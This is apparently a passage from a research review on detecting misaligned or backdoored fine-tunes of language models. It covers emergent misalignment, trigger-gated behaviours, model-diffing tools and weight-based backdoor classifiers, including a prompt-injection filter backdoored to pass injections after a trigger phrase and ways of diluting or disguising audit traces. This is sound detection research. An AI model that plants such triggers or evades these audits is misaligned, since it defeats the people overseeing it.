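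This supports the idea that a change spreads to prompts that the model represents similarly. But the relationship was much weaker in the last layer, at 26%, and when averaging over all the tokens of a prompt. The relationship also concerns the direction of the activation change, not how harmful the answer is.

### How reliable the effect is

Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, with two random seeds each. Only two models became misaligned with both seeds, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Using checkpoints saved during training, they found that the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task before misalignment became detectable, so stopping early avoided most of it. They therefore see emergent misalignment as a result of training for too long.

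A change can start before it is detected. Nadaf measured how much more probable misaligned answers became relative to aligned ones, which can reveal changes too small to affect the answers a model usually gives. The first training step on insecure code shifted this measure towards misalignment, and the size of the shift on each question predicted how far the measure would move over the next 375 steps. After those steps, the models still gave few misaligned answers.

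Insecure code also seems to be an unusually weak cause of misalignment in smaller models. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, on each of 13 harmful data sets. Averaged over the models, insecure code produced no misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' eight questions, while several other data sets clearly did. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found that risky financial advice raised the rate of misaligned answers in Llama-3.3-70B from 0% to 40.7%.

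Domingues and colleagues also measured eight kinds of bad behaviour directly, such as deception and discrimination, on about 3,200 test items. They left out items from the same domain as the training data. To compare behaviours that started at different rates, they calculated

Δ = (rate after − rate before)/(1 − rate before)

A Δ of 0 means no change and 1 means the behaviour is as frequent as possible. The average Δ was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, the worst affected model, and nearly zero for models trained on the same prompts with good answers. For the two most recent models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, the average was 0.079 and 0.001. Newer models may be more resistant, but Qwen3.8 has an unusual architecture in which the adapters could not change part of most layers. Domingues and colleagues also trained each combination only once.

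The controls do not always behave as they did in GPT-4o. Nadaf's models trained on insecure code gave 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers, while those trained on the same code with an educational purpose gave 4.5% to 8.0%. Only the more sensitive probability measure showed the expected result, with slightly more misalignment in the models trained without the educational purpose. The first training step pushed both kinds of model in nearly the same direction, but about 7% harder without the educational purpose.

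Wang and colleagues reported that 120 examples of secure code were enough to restore alignment in GPT-4o. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternated between training on risky and safe financial advice, and at first the model seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and most of this rapid recovery disappeared when the team matched the lengths. If a control differs in both length and content, an auditor could easily misjudge which one caused a change.

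### What keeps a behaviour behind its trigger

Even if harmful training tends to spread, a model like Khilar's can agree with wrong answers after "Quartz ledger:" and remain honest otherwise, probably because seven-eighths of its training examples lacked the trigger and had honest answers. In the toy example, adding everyday questions with normal answers would rule out the broad solution and force the model to learn the longer, narrow one.

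Dubiński and colleagues tested this kind of contrast with recipes. In one data set, 20% of the recipes were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. After training on it, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions. But when the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. The model had therefore learned a much looser condition than the one in the data, since this question mentioned fishing but didn't ask for a recipe.

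The contrasting examples do not need to resemble the harmful ones. Dubiński and colleagues also mixed insecure code with ordinary, helpful conversations. Even with 90% insecure code, less than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the usual questions were misaligned. When they instructed it to write its answers as Python strings, the rate was 25.0%. Training on insecure code for educational purposes was supposed to be a safe control, but in GPT-4.1, wording that resembled the training prompts raised misalignment from near zero to 7.1%.

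Mixing in good data does not always confine the behaviour, though. Wang and colleagues mixed right and wrong health advice, and the model became broadly misaligned when as little as 25% of the advice was wrong. This is probably because nothing in the health questions indicated whether the answer would be right or wrong. In the recipes, by contrast, the presence of fish predicted poison, and in the mixture of code and conversation, a programming request predicted insecure code. Good examples seem to confine a behaviour only if something in the prompt distinguishes them from the harmful ones.

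Narrow training data can change a model's behaviour broadly even when the change appears only with a trigger. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched facts about Hitler's life, such as his favourite composer, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions all asked for the answer in an unusual format, which became the trigger. The model took on Hitler's persona and became broadly misaligned when a prompt asked for this format, but behaved normally otherwise.

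### Harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals

Researchers knew before 2025 that fine-tuning could make models less safe. In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (not the Qi who worked on *GRRR*) found that models refused fewer harmful requests after training on a few harmless examples of an assistant that always obeys. Ordinary instruction data could have the same effect, as it did in Wei and colleagues' experiments, described in the previous section.

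This failure differs from emergent misalignment, in which the model gives harmful answers to harmless requests. Rao and colleagues tested their misaligned models on a standard set of harmful requests and found no strong effect. An auditor therefore needs to test for both failures.

Newer results on harmless data vary widely. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a 2025 study by Rim and colleagues in which harmless fine-tuning increased harmful responses by 6.51%. Domingues and colleagues trained controls on good answers and found that they barely changed, but four of the eight tests count a refusal as good behaviour, and the training was fairly gentle, with a single pass through the data at a low learning rate. Zhang and colleagues found some broad misalignment even after training on the most upvoted human answers to chemistry questions, and more after training on the most downvoted ones.

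The starting model also matters. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had no training to refuse harmful requests and already gave misaligned answers 7% of the time. Harmless data written by people raised this rate up to threefold, but the increase was mostly in the kinds of misaligned answers the model had given before.

### What a broad shift tells an auditor

Broad misalignment is easy to notice because a few dozen ordinary questions can reveal it, even without any knowledge of the training data. Looking inside the model can be more sensitive. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into often interpretable features. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", was more active in every misaligned model they examined and perfectly separated these models from the aligned ones. It was noticeably more active even when only 5%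 of the training data was bad and the model gave no misaligned answers. Schreiber and Goldstein describe work by Fierro and Roger that detected misalignment from weights alone, by comparing a fine-tuning update with a known misalignment direction. So far, this has worked only in models with about 7 billion parameters.

But an auditor cannot use a signal that appears in every misaligned model to tell what any one of them learned. The shift counts as behaviour-specific by the definition used here because matched controls with good answers mostly lack it, but training on insecure code produces it, and so does training on bad advice about many subjects. Weaker signals are even less specific. In Nadaf's experiments, the first training step on harmless conversations moved the probability measure towards misalignment slightly more than the first step on insecure code did.

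A detailed profile of behaviour can narrow down the possible causes. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code more often expressed a desire for control, while those trained on wrong advice more often gave users harmful advice. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tunes with identical scores on Betley and colleagues' eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, the models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight kinds of bad behaviour. But an auditor would need examples of fine-tunes with similar causes to match a profile to its cause, and the profile also depends on the base model. Activation differences on unrelated text can reveal the training topic of these models more directly.

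A negative result is also hard to interpret if the behaviour might have a trigger. The toxic persona feature's activity depends on the auditor's prompts, and Wang and colleagues did not test whether the feature also becomes more active in a model that misbehaves only in response to a trigger, such as a mention of fish.

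## Activation and output differences on unrelated text

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject also changes how it processes unrelated text. For example, a model trained on false baking tips processes a news article slightly differently from its base model, and this difference can reveal that the training was about cakes. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* introduced the Activation Difference Lens, a method for reading such traces. An auditor needs both models to use it, but doesn't need the training data or a guess about what to look for.

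### How the Activation Difference Lens works

The method first averages the middle-layer activation differences described in the first section over 10,000 random web texts, separately for each of the first five token positions. Averaging cancels most of the effect of individual texts, so the five resulting vectors show how fine-tuning shifts the model's activations regardless of the input.

The researchers then translated these vectors into words in two ways. Logit Lens treats a vector as if it came from the model's last layer and converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Patchscope uses a prompt that repeats a few words in the pattern "hello → hello" and ends with a question mark. It replaces the activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of the vector, and the model then tends to continue with a word related to what the vector represents. The words in the prompt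 affect the result, so the researchers used three prompts and kept only the tokens that ranked high in all of them.

The vectors can also steer the fine-tuned model. The researchers added a vector to its activations at every token while it answered 20 ordinary requests, making the vector as strong as they could while keeping the answers coherent. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model trained to love cats offered "a cozy cat coffee", and a model trained on risky financial advice began with "Triple the risk to make returns?"

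Finally, an AI agent based on GPT-5 reads the top 20 tokens from each translation method, along with a steered and an ordinary answer to each request. It can ask both models a few questions before describing the purpose of the fine-tuning. Another language model, which is given the true purpose, grades the description from 1 to 5.

### Results on 33 test models

The test models had between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, one for each combination of five sets of facts and four original models. Six had learned to give harmful advice of the kind that causes emergent misalignment, and six had learned to play a guessing game in which they give hints about a secret word. The last one had learned to express a love of cats from training on lists of numbers. None of these behaviours depended on a trigger.

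| Agent | Questions allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the Activation Difference Lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With the Activation Difference Lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Only chatting with the models | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent with the lens did much better with no questions than the chat-only agent did with 50. The chat-only agent did very well on the models trained to play a guessing game, which they do openly, but poorly on most of the others. The lens's advantage did not depend on GPT-5's reasoning ability. In a single run, a version of GPT-5 without extended reasoning reached grade 2 for 97% of the models with the lens and 12% without it.

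A grade of 2 requires little, however. For a false-fact model, the agent only has to identify the rough topic. For a harmful-advice model, it has to identify the subject or notice that the model gives advice in an unusual way. The 91% therefore mostly measures how often the agent identified what the training was about. For a false-fact model, a grade of 4 requires the agent to identify about a quarter of the planted facts in general terms or a tenth of them exactly.

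In these tests, the base model had usually been through chat training, so the activation difference contained only the narrow fine-tuning. An auditor may have only the model from before chat training. The researchers repeated the comparison with such models for five sets of false facts in Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B. The trace was weaker, but the agent's grades did not change significantly. The trace of a narrow fine-tune can therefore remain visible even when the difference also includes the changes from chat training.

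### Why the trace appears on every text

The researchers suspected a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, fine-tuning can improve the model's predictions by making cake-related words more likely regardless of context. This bias would then persist on unrelated text, where it is useless or harmful.

To test this, they restored the base model's activations along the direction of the trace and left everything else in the fine-tuned model alone:

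h(new) = P h(base) + (I − P) h(fine-tuned), where P = δ̄δ̄ᵀ/‖δ̄‖²

δ̄ is the averaged difference and I is the identity matrix. P keeps the part of a vector that lies along δ̄, and I − P keeps the rest. If δ̄ pointed along the first coordinate, the formula would replace the first number in the activation with the base model's value and keep the others.

If the trace is overfitting, this replacement should make predictions worse on the fine-tuning documents and better on ordinary web text. On average across three sets of false facts, both happened in Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B. In Gemma 3 1B, predictions became clearly worse on the fine-tuning documents but also slightly worse on web text. The researchers think this happened because Gemma's activations had moved so far from the base model's that restoring them along almost any direction causes damage. Control directions, taken from differences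 between random pairs of the base model's activations, also did more harm in Gemma than in the other two models.

This is good evidence that the trace helps the model predict the training documents. But those documents also contain headings, scientific phrasing and a lot of ordinary baking vocabulary, and the test measured how well the model predicted all of this text together. It did not measure whether the model still treated the false facts as true after the trace was removed, so the trace could mainly help the model predict the documents' subject and style.

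Most of the test models were LoRA fine-tunes, but full fine-tuning also leaves the trace. Three models fully fine-tuned on the same documents had slightly stronger traces than the LoRA versions. In the fully fine-tuned Gemma model, the tokens related to the training were readable from its activations alone, without subtracting the base model's.

### Diluting the training data

If the trace comes from a theme shared by every training sample, adding samples without that theme should weaken the trace. The researchers kept 40,000 synthetic documents about a false fact and added between 4,000 and 80,000 ordinary web texts. Even one web text for every ten synthetic documents greatly reduced the trace. With equal numbers of each, no agent averaged above grade 2. With twice as much web text as synthetic documents, steering had almost no effect beyond that of an ordinary answer.

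A simplified calculation suggests why a small amount of unrelated text has such a large effect. Suppose training can change only the probability a model assigns to a text being about cakes, and this probability is the same for every text. If every training text is about cakes, raising the probability always improves the model's predictions, so training never stops raising it. If one text in eleven is about something else, the best odds are 10 to 1, because higher odds lose more on the unrelated texts than they gain on the others. With equal numbers, the best odds are even. A real model can also learn to expect cakes only when the text so far suggests them, but training does little to teach it this unless some texts are about other things.

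Even 50% is far higher than the share of web pages about cakes, which may be why some relevant tokens remained in Qwen3 1.7B at every level of dilution.

Dilution also weakened belief in the planted facts in some models. The researchers measured belief with multiple-choice questions, open questions and a task in which the model had to choose between a true and a false account. In Llama 3.2 1B, the trace disappeared at the lowest level of dilution, but belief in the false facts fell too, so an auditor would find less in that model partly because the planted belief was weaker. In Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B, belief fell much less than the trace did, so much of the trace was not necessary for the behaviour.

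In the harmful-advice models, mixing ordinary conversations into the training data also weakened the trace without removing the misalignment. The subject of the harmful advice affected the rate of misaligned answers far more than mixing did. In this case the agent could still use the weakened trace, and its grades stayed above those of the best chat-only agent.

Two other ways to reduce the trace worked less well. Training on fewer documents weakened the planted facts as well as the trace. Removing the trace's directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced the trace only modestly, probably because the model could learn a similar bias along other directions.

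### Broad training leaves a weaker trace

Ordinary post-training uses varied data, so by the same reasoning it should leave little trace. The researchers compared Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B with their chat-trained versions and found almost no trace. The one apparent exception was at a single token position in Qwen3 1.7B, where seven Chinese phrases such as "on the basis of" counted as relevant. The models' training data is not public, so the researchers substituted a public collection of conversations and gave the grader only a general description of chat training. This makes any trace harder to recognise.

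It also helps explain why the cake documents remained visible on top of chat training. If chat training adds little readable content to the average activation on web text, it cannot hide much of what the cake documents add there.

Training for a professional domain fell between the two extremes. The researchers tested three versions of a 3-billion-parameter model that can process images. Another group had adapted one version to medical images, one to food and one to satellite pictures. Relevant tokens were nearly absent and steering had only a small effect, but the agent given only the lens results still did better than the chat-only agent did with 50 questions. The agent with the lens results did worse when it could also ask five questions, because it could not send images and used its questions to describe imaginary ones.

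### Whether the trace shows the domain or the behaviour

A matched control for the cake model would be trained on the same number of documents, in the same style, but with correct baking advice. *Narrow Finetuning* does not include such controls. The trace seems to come from what all the documents share, so a model trained on correct advice would probably also produce tokens such as "Culinary" and write about cakes when steered. Most of the trace therefore belongs to the domain part of the update, by the definitions used here.

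Some of the results are harder to explain this way. The cat-loving model was trained only on lists of numbers produced by another model with the same preference. The lists contain nothing about animals, yet the agent identified the preference without asking the model any questions. The trace in this model therefore shows a behaviour that could not be inferred from the subject of the training data. This is only one model, though, and the evidence would be stronger with a control trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

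The harmful-advice models fall in between. For three of the six, the agent recognised from the lens results alone that something was wrong with the training data or the model's behaviour. It therefore identified more than the domain, but it could have inferred a lot from the style of the steered text, such as a financial model's advice to triple one's risk. Sound advice on aggressive investing might produce a similar trace.

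These results also suggest that testing auditing methods on narrowly trained models can be misleading. Such models are popular test cases because their hidden behaviour is known exactly. But if all of the training data has one theme, a method can succeed by finding the theme, and its success rate will be weak evidence that it can detect a behaviour learned during months of varied post-training. The researchers recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible while checking that the model still learns the behaviour. Models trained this way are harder tests, although nobody has shown that they otherwise resemble models that acquired a behaviour naturally.

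### Comparing outputs with Diff Mining

The Activation Difference Lens averages over texts before translating the result into words, so it works best for a shift that is nearly the same on every text. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) reverses the order by first looking for words that fine-tuning has made more likely in each context and then counting how often each word appears.

The method uses logits, the scores that a model gives to every possible next token before converting them into probabilities. For a token v after a text x, the difference is

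Δᵛ(x) = logit(fine-tuned) − logit(base)

With the recommended settings, the method runs both models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 web texts, which gives 30,000 contexts. For each context, it lists the 100 tokens whose logits have risen most. It then ranks tokens by how many lists they appear in. An auditor needs the full logits from both models, which must share a vocabulary, but doesn't need access to weights or activations.

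Counting can detect tokens that fine-tuning promotes only sometimes, as well as tokens that remain far too unlikely for the model to write, because only the change in a token's score matters. Experiments with the Activation Difference Lens had already given a reason to expect outputs to be informative. The translated tokens became more relevant in later layers and were most relevant in the last layer, just before the model produces its logits.

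Kocher and colleagues tested Diff Mining on Qwen3 1.7B models trained on the false baking tips. The training data ranged from synthetic documents alone to a mix with twice as much web text as synthetic documents. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens at every level of dilution, and the agent's grades were also higher. But they tested only one set of facts in one model, and compared Diff Mining only with the Logit Lens version of the Activation Difference Lens, which is weaker than the Patchscope version. The results support using logits on diluted models, but don't establish how large the advantage is in general.

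They also tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from the auditing study described earlier. It had learned false beliefs about 52 reward-model biases, such as that recipes score better if they contain chocolate, and had then been trained to hide them. On ordinary web text, "AI" was among the 100 most promoted tokens in about 60% of contexts, "Kotlin" in 14.9% and "chocolate" in 12.5%. The vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens, so a randomly chosen token would be in the top 100 less than 0.1% of the time. The top tokens were related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs.

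The choice of text affected which beliefs appeared. Colour words appeared with multilingual text, matching a belief about answers in Spanish. The word "odds" appeared with school maths problems, matching a belief about how to write probabilities. An auditor who uses only English web text could therefore miss behaviours that depend on the language or task.

These tokens indicate only subjects, so the auditor still has to work out the behaviour. "Kotlin" names a programming language, but the planted belief was that reward models penalise one particular feature of Kotlin code. By about thirtieth place, the ranking also contains "for", "in" and "to", each at nearly 8%. Matching tokens to beliefs is also easier with the list of beliefs at hand. Some of the 52 beliefs concern subjects as broad as maths, poetry and technology, so a few matches could be accidental. Running the same matching on a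 fine-tune without the beliefs would show how many matches to expect by chance.

Diff Mining can also separate several themes. It puts the logit increases into a large table M, with one row per context and one column per token, and approximates it as

M ≈ WH

Each row of H is a topic, a group of tokens that tend to rise together, and W records how strongly each topic appears in each context. Neither W nor H has negative entries, so topics can only add to each other. In a model trained on both false baking tips and false claims about comments in Python code, one topic contained baking words and another contained words about code. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the synthetic documents. This third topic clearly reflects the domain part of the update, because the headings have nothing to do with either false claim.

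Training on broader data can leave a readable trace in the logits too. In a Llama model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, the top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Okay", which reflect a way of writing rather than a subject. Unexpectedly, diluting the training data with web text often promoted pornographic words. Kocher and colleagues suggest that earlier training had suppressed these words and that more web text brought them back. An auditor without reference fine-tunes could easily mistake this effect for a planted behaviour.

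### Crosscoders and false differences

Both methods so far produce lists of words. A crosscoder looks for concepts inside the two models, including those that appear only in certain texts. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced it as a variant of the sparse autoencoder. It learns one set of features for both models, with two vectors for each feature, and reconstructs their activations as

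h(base) ≈ Σ fⱼ dⱼ(base) and h(chat) ≈ Σ fⱼ dⱼ(chat)

The number fⱼ is the strength of feature j in a given text and is the same for both models. Each model has its own vector dⱼ, which shows how it represents the feature. If the base model's vector has length zero, the feature seems to exist only in the chat model, so chat training appears to have created it.

Features that appear exclusive to one model are often misleading. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues) reported preliminary evidence that they tend to be active in many texts and to mix several meanings. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and found that many supposedly new features were also present in the base model.

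One cause is the penalty that keeps the number of active features small, which also penalises the length of their vectors. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, and training sets the base vector's length d to minimise (0.3 − d)² + 0.7d, where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the penalty. The minimum is at d = 0, where the total is 0.09, compared with 0.21 for an accurate vector with d = 0.3. For the chat model, the best length under the same penalty is 0.65. The concept therefore looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has it at nearly a third of the strength. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

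The other cause, latent decoupling, occurs when the crosscoder represents a shared concept with a different feature in each model. This incurs the same penalty as using one shared feature, so training doesn't favour the accurate description. The team found pairs of features whose vectors pointed in exactly the same direction, even though each feature appeared to be exclusive to a different model.

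To detect both errors, they calculated how much of a feature's chat vector is present in each model's activations. For each model, they found the number β that minimises

Σ ‖β fⱼ(x) dⱼ(chat) − h(x)‖²

over many texts x, and divided the base model's β by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 indicates a feature that really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 indicates one that is equally present in both. The concept in the example would have a ratio of 0.3. Most of the 3,176 features that the original type of crosscoder classified as exclusive to the chat model suffered from at least one of the two errors.

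The remedy was BatchTopK, a different way of limiting active features. It keeps only the strongest features, about 100 per token in this experiment, without penalising the length of their vectors. The crosscoder trained with BatchTopK classified fewer features as exclusive to the chat model, but more of them really were. They included features for false information, questions about the model itself, several kinds of refusal, and the special tokens that mark turns in a conversation.

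Chat training does leave identifiable changes, even though the Activation Difference Lens found almost none. The results are compatible because a feature for refusing harmful requests is rarely active at the start of a random web page, so an average over such pages would miss it. The crosscoder's training data also included conversations.

### Crosscoders for narrow fine-tunes

Narrow fine-tuning is difficult for crosscoders for the opposite reason. A crosscoder learns to reconstruct activations from both models, and nearly everything in those activations is shared. A small change that matters for behaviour contributes little to the reconstruction error, so the crosscoder rarely uses one of its limited number of active features to represent it.

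Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, gave the difference its own term in the training objective:

L(Δ) = ‖(h(fine-tuned) − h(base)) − (D(fine-tuned) − D(base)) z‖²

D contains each model's feature vectors, and z contains the feature strengths. The method reserves 20% of the features for what the models share and excludes them from this term, so only the other 80% can explain the difference. The base model answered half of 200,000 prompts on general subjects, the fine-tuned model answered the other half, and both models then processed all the answers. The fine-tuned model's answers are more likely than random web text to contain signs of what it learned.

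The evaluation of the Delta-Crosscoder covered ten models of the same four kinds as before, and the three features in each whose vectors were longest in the fine-tuned model relative to the base model. Success required a feature whose most typical texts matched the training and which changed the model's behaviour in the expected way when added or subtracted. The Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, an earlier variant with reserved shared features on six, and two ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders on four or five.

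Steering with these features gives some evidence that they represent the trained behaviour as well as its domain. The original model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F for cakes, but endorsed the claim after Kassem and colleagues added the main feature from the cake model. A feature that represented only baking should not have this effect, although one that made the model imitate the training documents might. The results for the cat-loving model were less clear. Steering had weak effects on general questions, and adding the feature to the original model made it express affection for dogs and elephants as well as cats.

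The Delta-Crosscoder's results were about as informative as those of the Activation Difference Lens for false facts, harmful advice and the guessing game, but less so for the cat-loving model. This comparison used the best published scores for the lens. The lens's agent could question the models, while the crosscoder's grader saw only a fixed set of examples. However, the crosscoder needed about 200 million tokens of text for each pair of models, while the lens needs only the first five tokens of 10,000 texts. By default, the crosscoder's training text also included the fine-tuning data, which an auditor usually does not have. The team reports that leaving this data out did not change the results qualitatively.

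To check for false discoveries, a Delta-Crosscoder was trained on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with one copy standing in for the fine-tuned model. Each feature has one vector per copy. The stand-in's share of the two vectors' total length was between 0.492 and 0.506 for every feature, where 0.5 means the vectors are equally long. No feature stood out, so the method produced no false discoveries in this test.

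An auditor has to distinguish a planted behaviour from the effects of harmless fine-tuning. Any harmless fine-tune would also produce features with unequal vectors, and the test on identical models cannot show how unequal they would be. Comparing the cake model with several models fine-tuned on correct baking advice would show whether their features stand out just as much.

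## Classifiers trained to tell backdoored adapters from clean ones

Most of the comparisons in the previous section lacked a set of harmless fine-tunes to show what ordinary change looks like. Supervised classifiers start from such a set. Researchers train many clean and backdoored adapters, describe each one with a few numerical features, and fit a rule that predicts which group a new adapter belongs to. The rule uses only the adapter's weights. Two studies from 2026 report rules that separated the groups perfectly. But the features that worked best in one study worked poorly in the other, so we should check what the rules detected.

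### From an adapter to a label

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, described each adapter with 20 numbers, five for each of the four attention matrices in layer 21. The five are the update's size, its largest singular value, its concentration, the entropy of its singular values (the logarithm of the entropy effective rank) and its kurtosis, which is high when a few entries are much larger than the rest. The concentration is

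E = σ₁/(σ₁ + … + σᵣ)

The small update in the first section has singular values 10 and 5, so E = 10/15 = 0.67. An update with singular values 11 and 2 has the same energy, because 100 + 25 = 121 + 4 = 125, but its E is 11/13 = 0.85. A threshold of 0.75 on E can therefore distinguish the two updates even though they are the same size. With 20 features, the team used logistic regression, which learns a weight for each feature and turns the weighted sum into a score between 0 and 1.

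A separate classifier was built for each of three base models: Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. Each was trained on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters and tested on 50 more of each. The clean adapters came from eight public data sets covering instructions, maths, science questions, code and sentiment. The poisoned ones were trained to respond to the rare string "cf" or the phrase "Important update:", which appeared in 1%, 3% or 5% of their training examples. All three classifiers labelled every test adapter correctly.

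The table shows the AUC for each feature used alone, averaged over the four matrices. The AUC is the probability that a random poisoned adapter scores higher than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If poisoned adapters tended to score lower on a feature, the team reversed the comparison.

| Feature | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
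| Largest singular value | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Concentration | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Entropy | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Kurtosis | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, found that size worked best for telling backdoored adapters from clean ones. Lelle's adapters turned Qwen 2.5 1.5B into a filter for prompt injections, which are malicious instructions in a user's input. The backdoored filters learned to label an injection "BENIGN" when it began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". Lelle compared 4 clean adapters, trained with different seeds, with 30 poisoned ones, whose training sets added 15 to 24 poisoned examples to the 546 ordinary ones.

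The best feature measures how unevenly training changed the adapter's 196 matrices. It is the standard deviation, across the matrices, of the typical size of an entry, ‖ΔW‖/√(rows × columns), which is √(125/4) = 5.6 for the small update above. Every poisoned adapter scored above every clean one, for an AUC of 1.000. The average size of the MLP updates did almost as well, at 0.992. Several measures of concentration were barely better than guessing, at 0.52 to 0.64, although entropy in the MLP matrices reached 0.92.

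Both results could be right, because the clean groups are so different. Lelle's clean adapters differ only in their seed, so even a small increase in size is detectable. In Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' collection, the same increase could easily be hidden by the differences between eight data sets. They also examined only attention matrices, where poisoning increased the size of Lelle's updates by 0.4% to 1.4%, compared with 1.9% to 2.9% in the MLP matrices.

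### What the perfect scores measure

A classifier can succeed without detecting backdoors if the backdoored and clean adapters differ in some other way. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues don't report the number of training steps or the learning rate for either group, or which data they mixed the poisoned examples into. If the poisoned adapters all came from one data set or from shorter runs, the classifier could have learned to recognise that instead.

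Update size alone does not explain their result, since its AUC was only about 0.6. But the features that worked better also depend on the training recipe. In Altaf's experiments, training for longer on the same Python data made the update less concentrated, and switching from Wikipedia to Python had the same effect on one model. The test set could not show whether the classifier relied on such differences, because it used the same two triggers as the training set and its clean adapters came from four of the same eight data sets.

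Some evidence suggests that the backdoor itself left a trace in the adapters' weights. The payload included the word "HACKED", and the team checked whether the strongest output direction of one Llama matrix pushed the model towards pieces of that word. They recorded the position of the first such piece among the top 20 tokens, using 21 if there was none. The average position was 21.0 for clean adapters, and 20.35, 9.59 and 4.75 for adapters trained on 1%, 3% and 5% poisoned data. A difference in learning rate would not produce the payload's own word. At 1%, however, pieces of the word almost never appeared in the top 20, so the classifier must have used something else to recognise those adapters. That could be a subtler trace of the backdoor or a difference in how the team trained the clean and backdoored adapters.

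Lelle's comparison is better controlled. Every adapter had 200 training steps at the same learning rate, so those settings cannot explain the separation between backdoored and clean adapters. But the clean adapters' training data did not contain the trigger, so they are not matched controls. The feature could reflect training on the new phrase or on the conflicting labels, whether or not the model learned the backdoor.

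Lelle's results suggest that this is happening. The highest score among the four clean adapters was 10.52 (in units of 0.00001). Three other adapters, trained with 3, 5 and 10 poisoned examples, scored 10.60, 11.01 and 11.13. Their backdoors did not work: the trigger succeeded on at most 1.7% of malicious prompts, the same rate as for a clean adapter. The rule would still label all three as backdoored, and two of them scored higher than the average adapter with 20 poisoned examples (10.85), whose backdoor usually worked. Each of the three is a single run, but together they indicate that the score reflects exposure to the poisoned data more than the behaviour. Training on the same triggered prompts with correct labels would show how much the trigger phrase alone contributes.

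Size was also an imperfect guide to which matrices produced the behaviour. Lelle ran one backdoored adapter but replaced the outputs of one kind of MLP matrix in four neighbouring layers with those of a clean adapter. Replacing the kind that had grown most reduced the attack's success rate from 73% to 10% at best, while replacing the kind that had grown least reduced it to 3%.

Having only four clean adapters is a separate weakness. Lelle set the threshold at the highest of their scores. A fifth clean adapter from the same recipe would be equally likely to rank anywhere among the five, so it would have a one in five chance of exceeding the threshold. The feature may separate the two groups well on average, but a perfect score with four clean adapters is weak evidence that the false alarm rate is low.

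### Other recipes and other attacks

Khilar tested clean models trained with an unfamiliar recipe. Khilar's method needs no labelled backdoors, but it also sets its threshold at the highest score among clean models. It wrongly flagged two of six clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling every update to the typical size of a clean one removed both false alarms, and the method still caught every backdoor in that experiment. But rescaling corrects only for size, and a different recipe can also change how concentrated an update is.

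Lelle's thresholds did not transfer between adapter ranks either. The threshold for rank 16 missed all three poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged all three clean ones at rank 32. Within each rank, the same feature separated poisoned from clean adapters perfectly, so an auditor could set a new threshold for each rank. An auditor can read the rank from the adapter's files, but the learning rate and number of steps are often unavailable, so the auditor may not know which clean adapters to compare with.

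Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest tests of transfer in *PEFTGuard*. They built a collection of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters and trained a neural network to classify them from their weights, without first reducing each matrix to a few statistics. The collection covers several base models, five kinds of adapter, and tasks such as sentiment classification, question answering and following instructions. The triggers include inserted words or sentences, writing styles and sentence structures. Accuracy was close to 100% in most cases. The classifiers could also detect backdoors from attacks they had not been trained on, and in new kinds of adapter and at new ranks.

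That makes it less likely that the classifier had just memorised one trigger. But the same team produced the whole collection, so these tests don't show how well the classifier would work on adapters from thousands of other people with their own data and training habits. The team also tested five ways of altering an adapter's weights to evade detection, from random noise to changes calculated to mislead the classifier, and reports that the classifier remained robust.

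### Larger models

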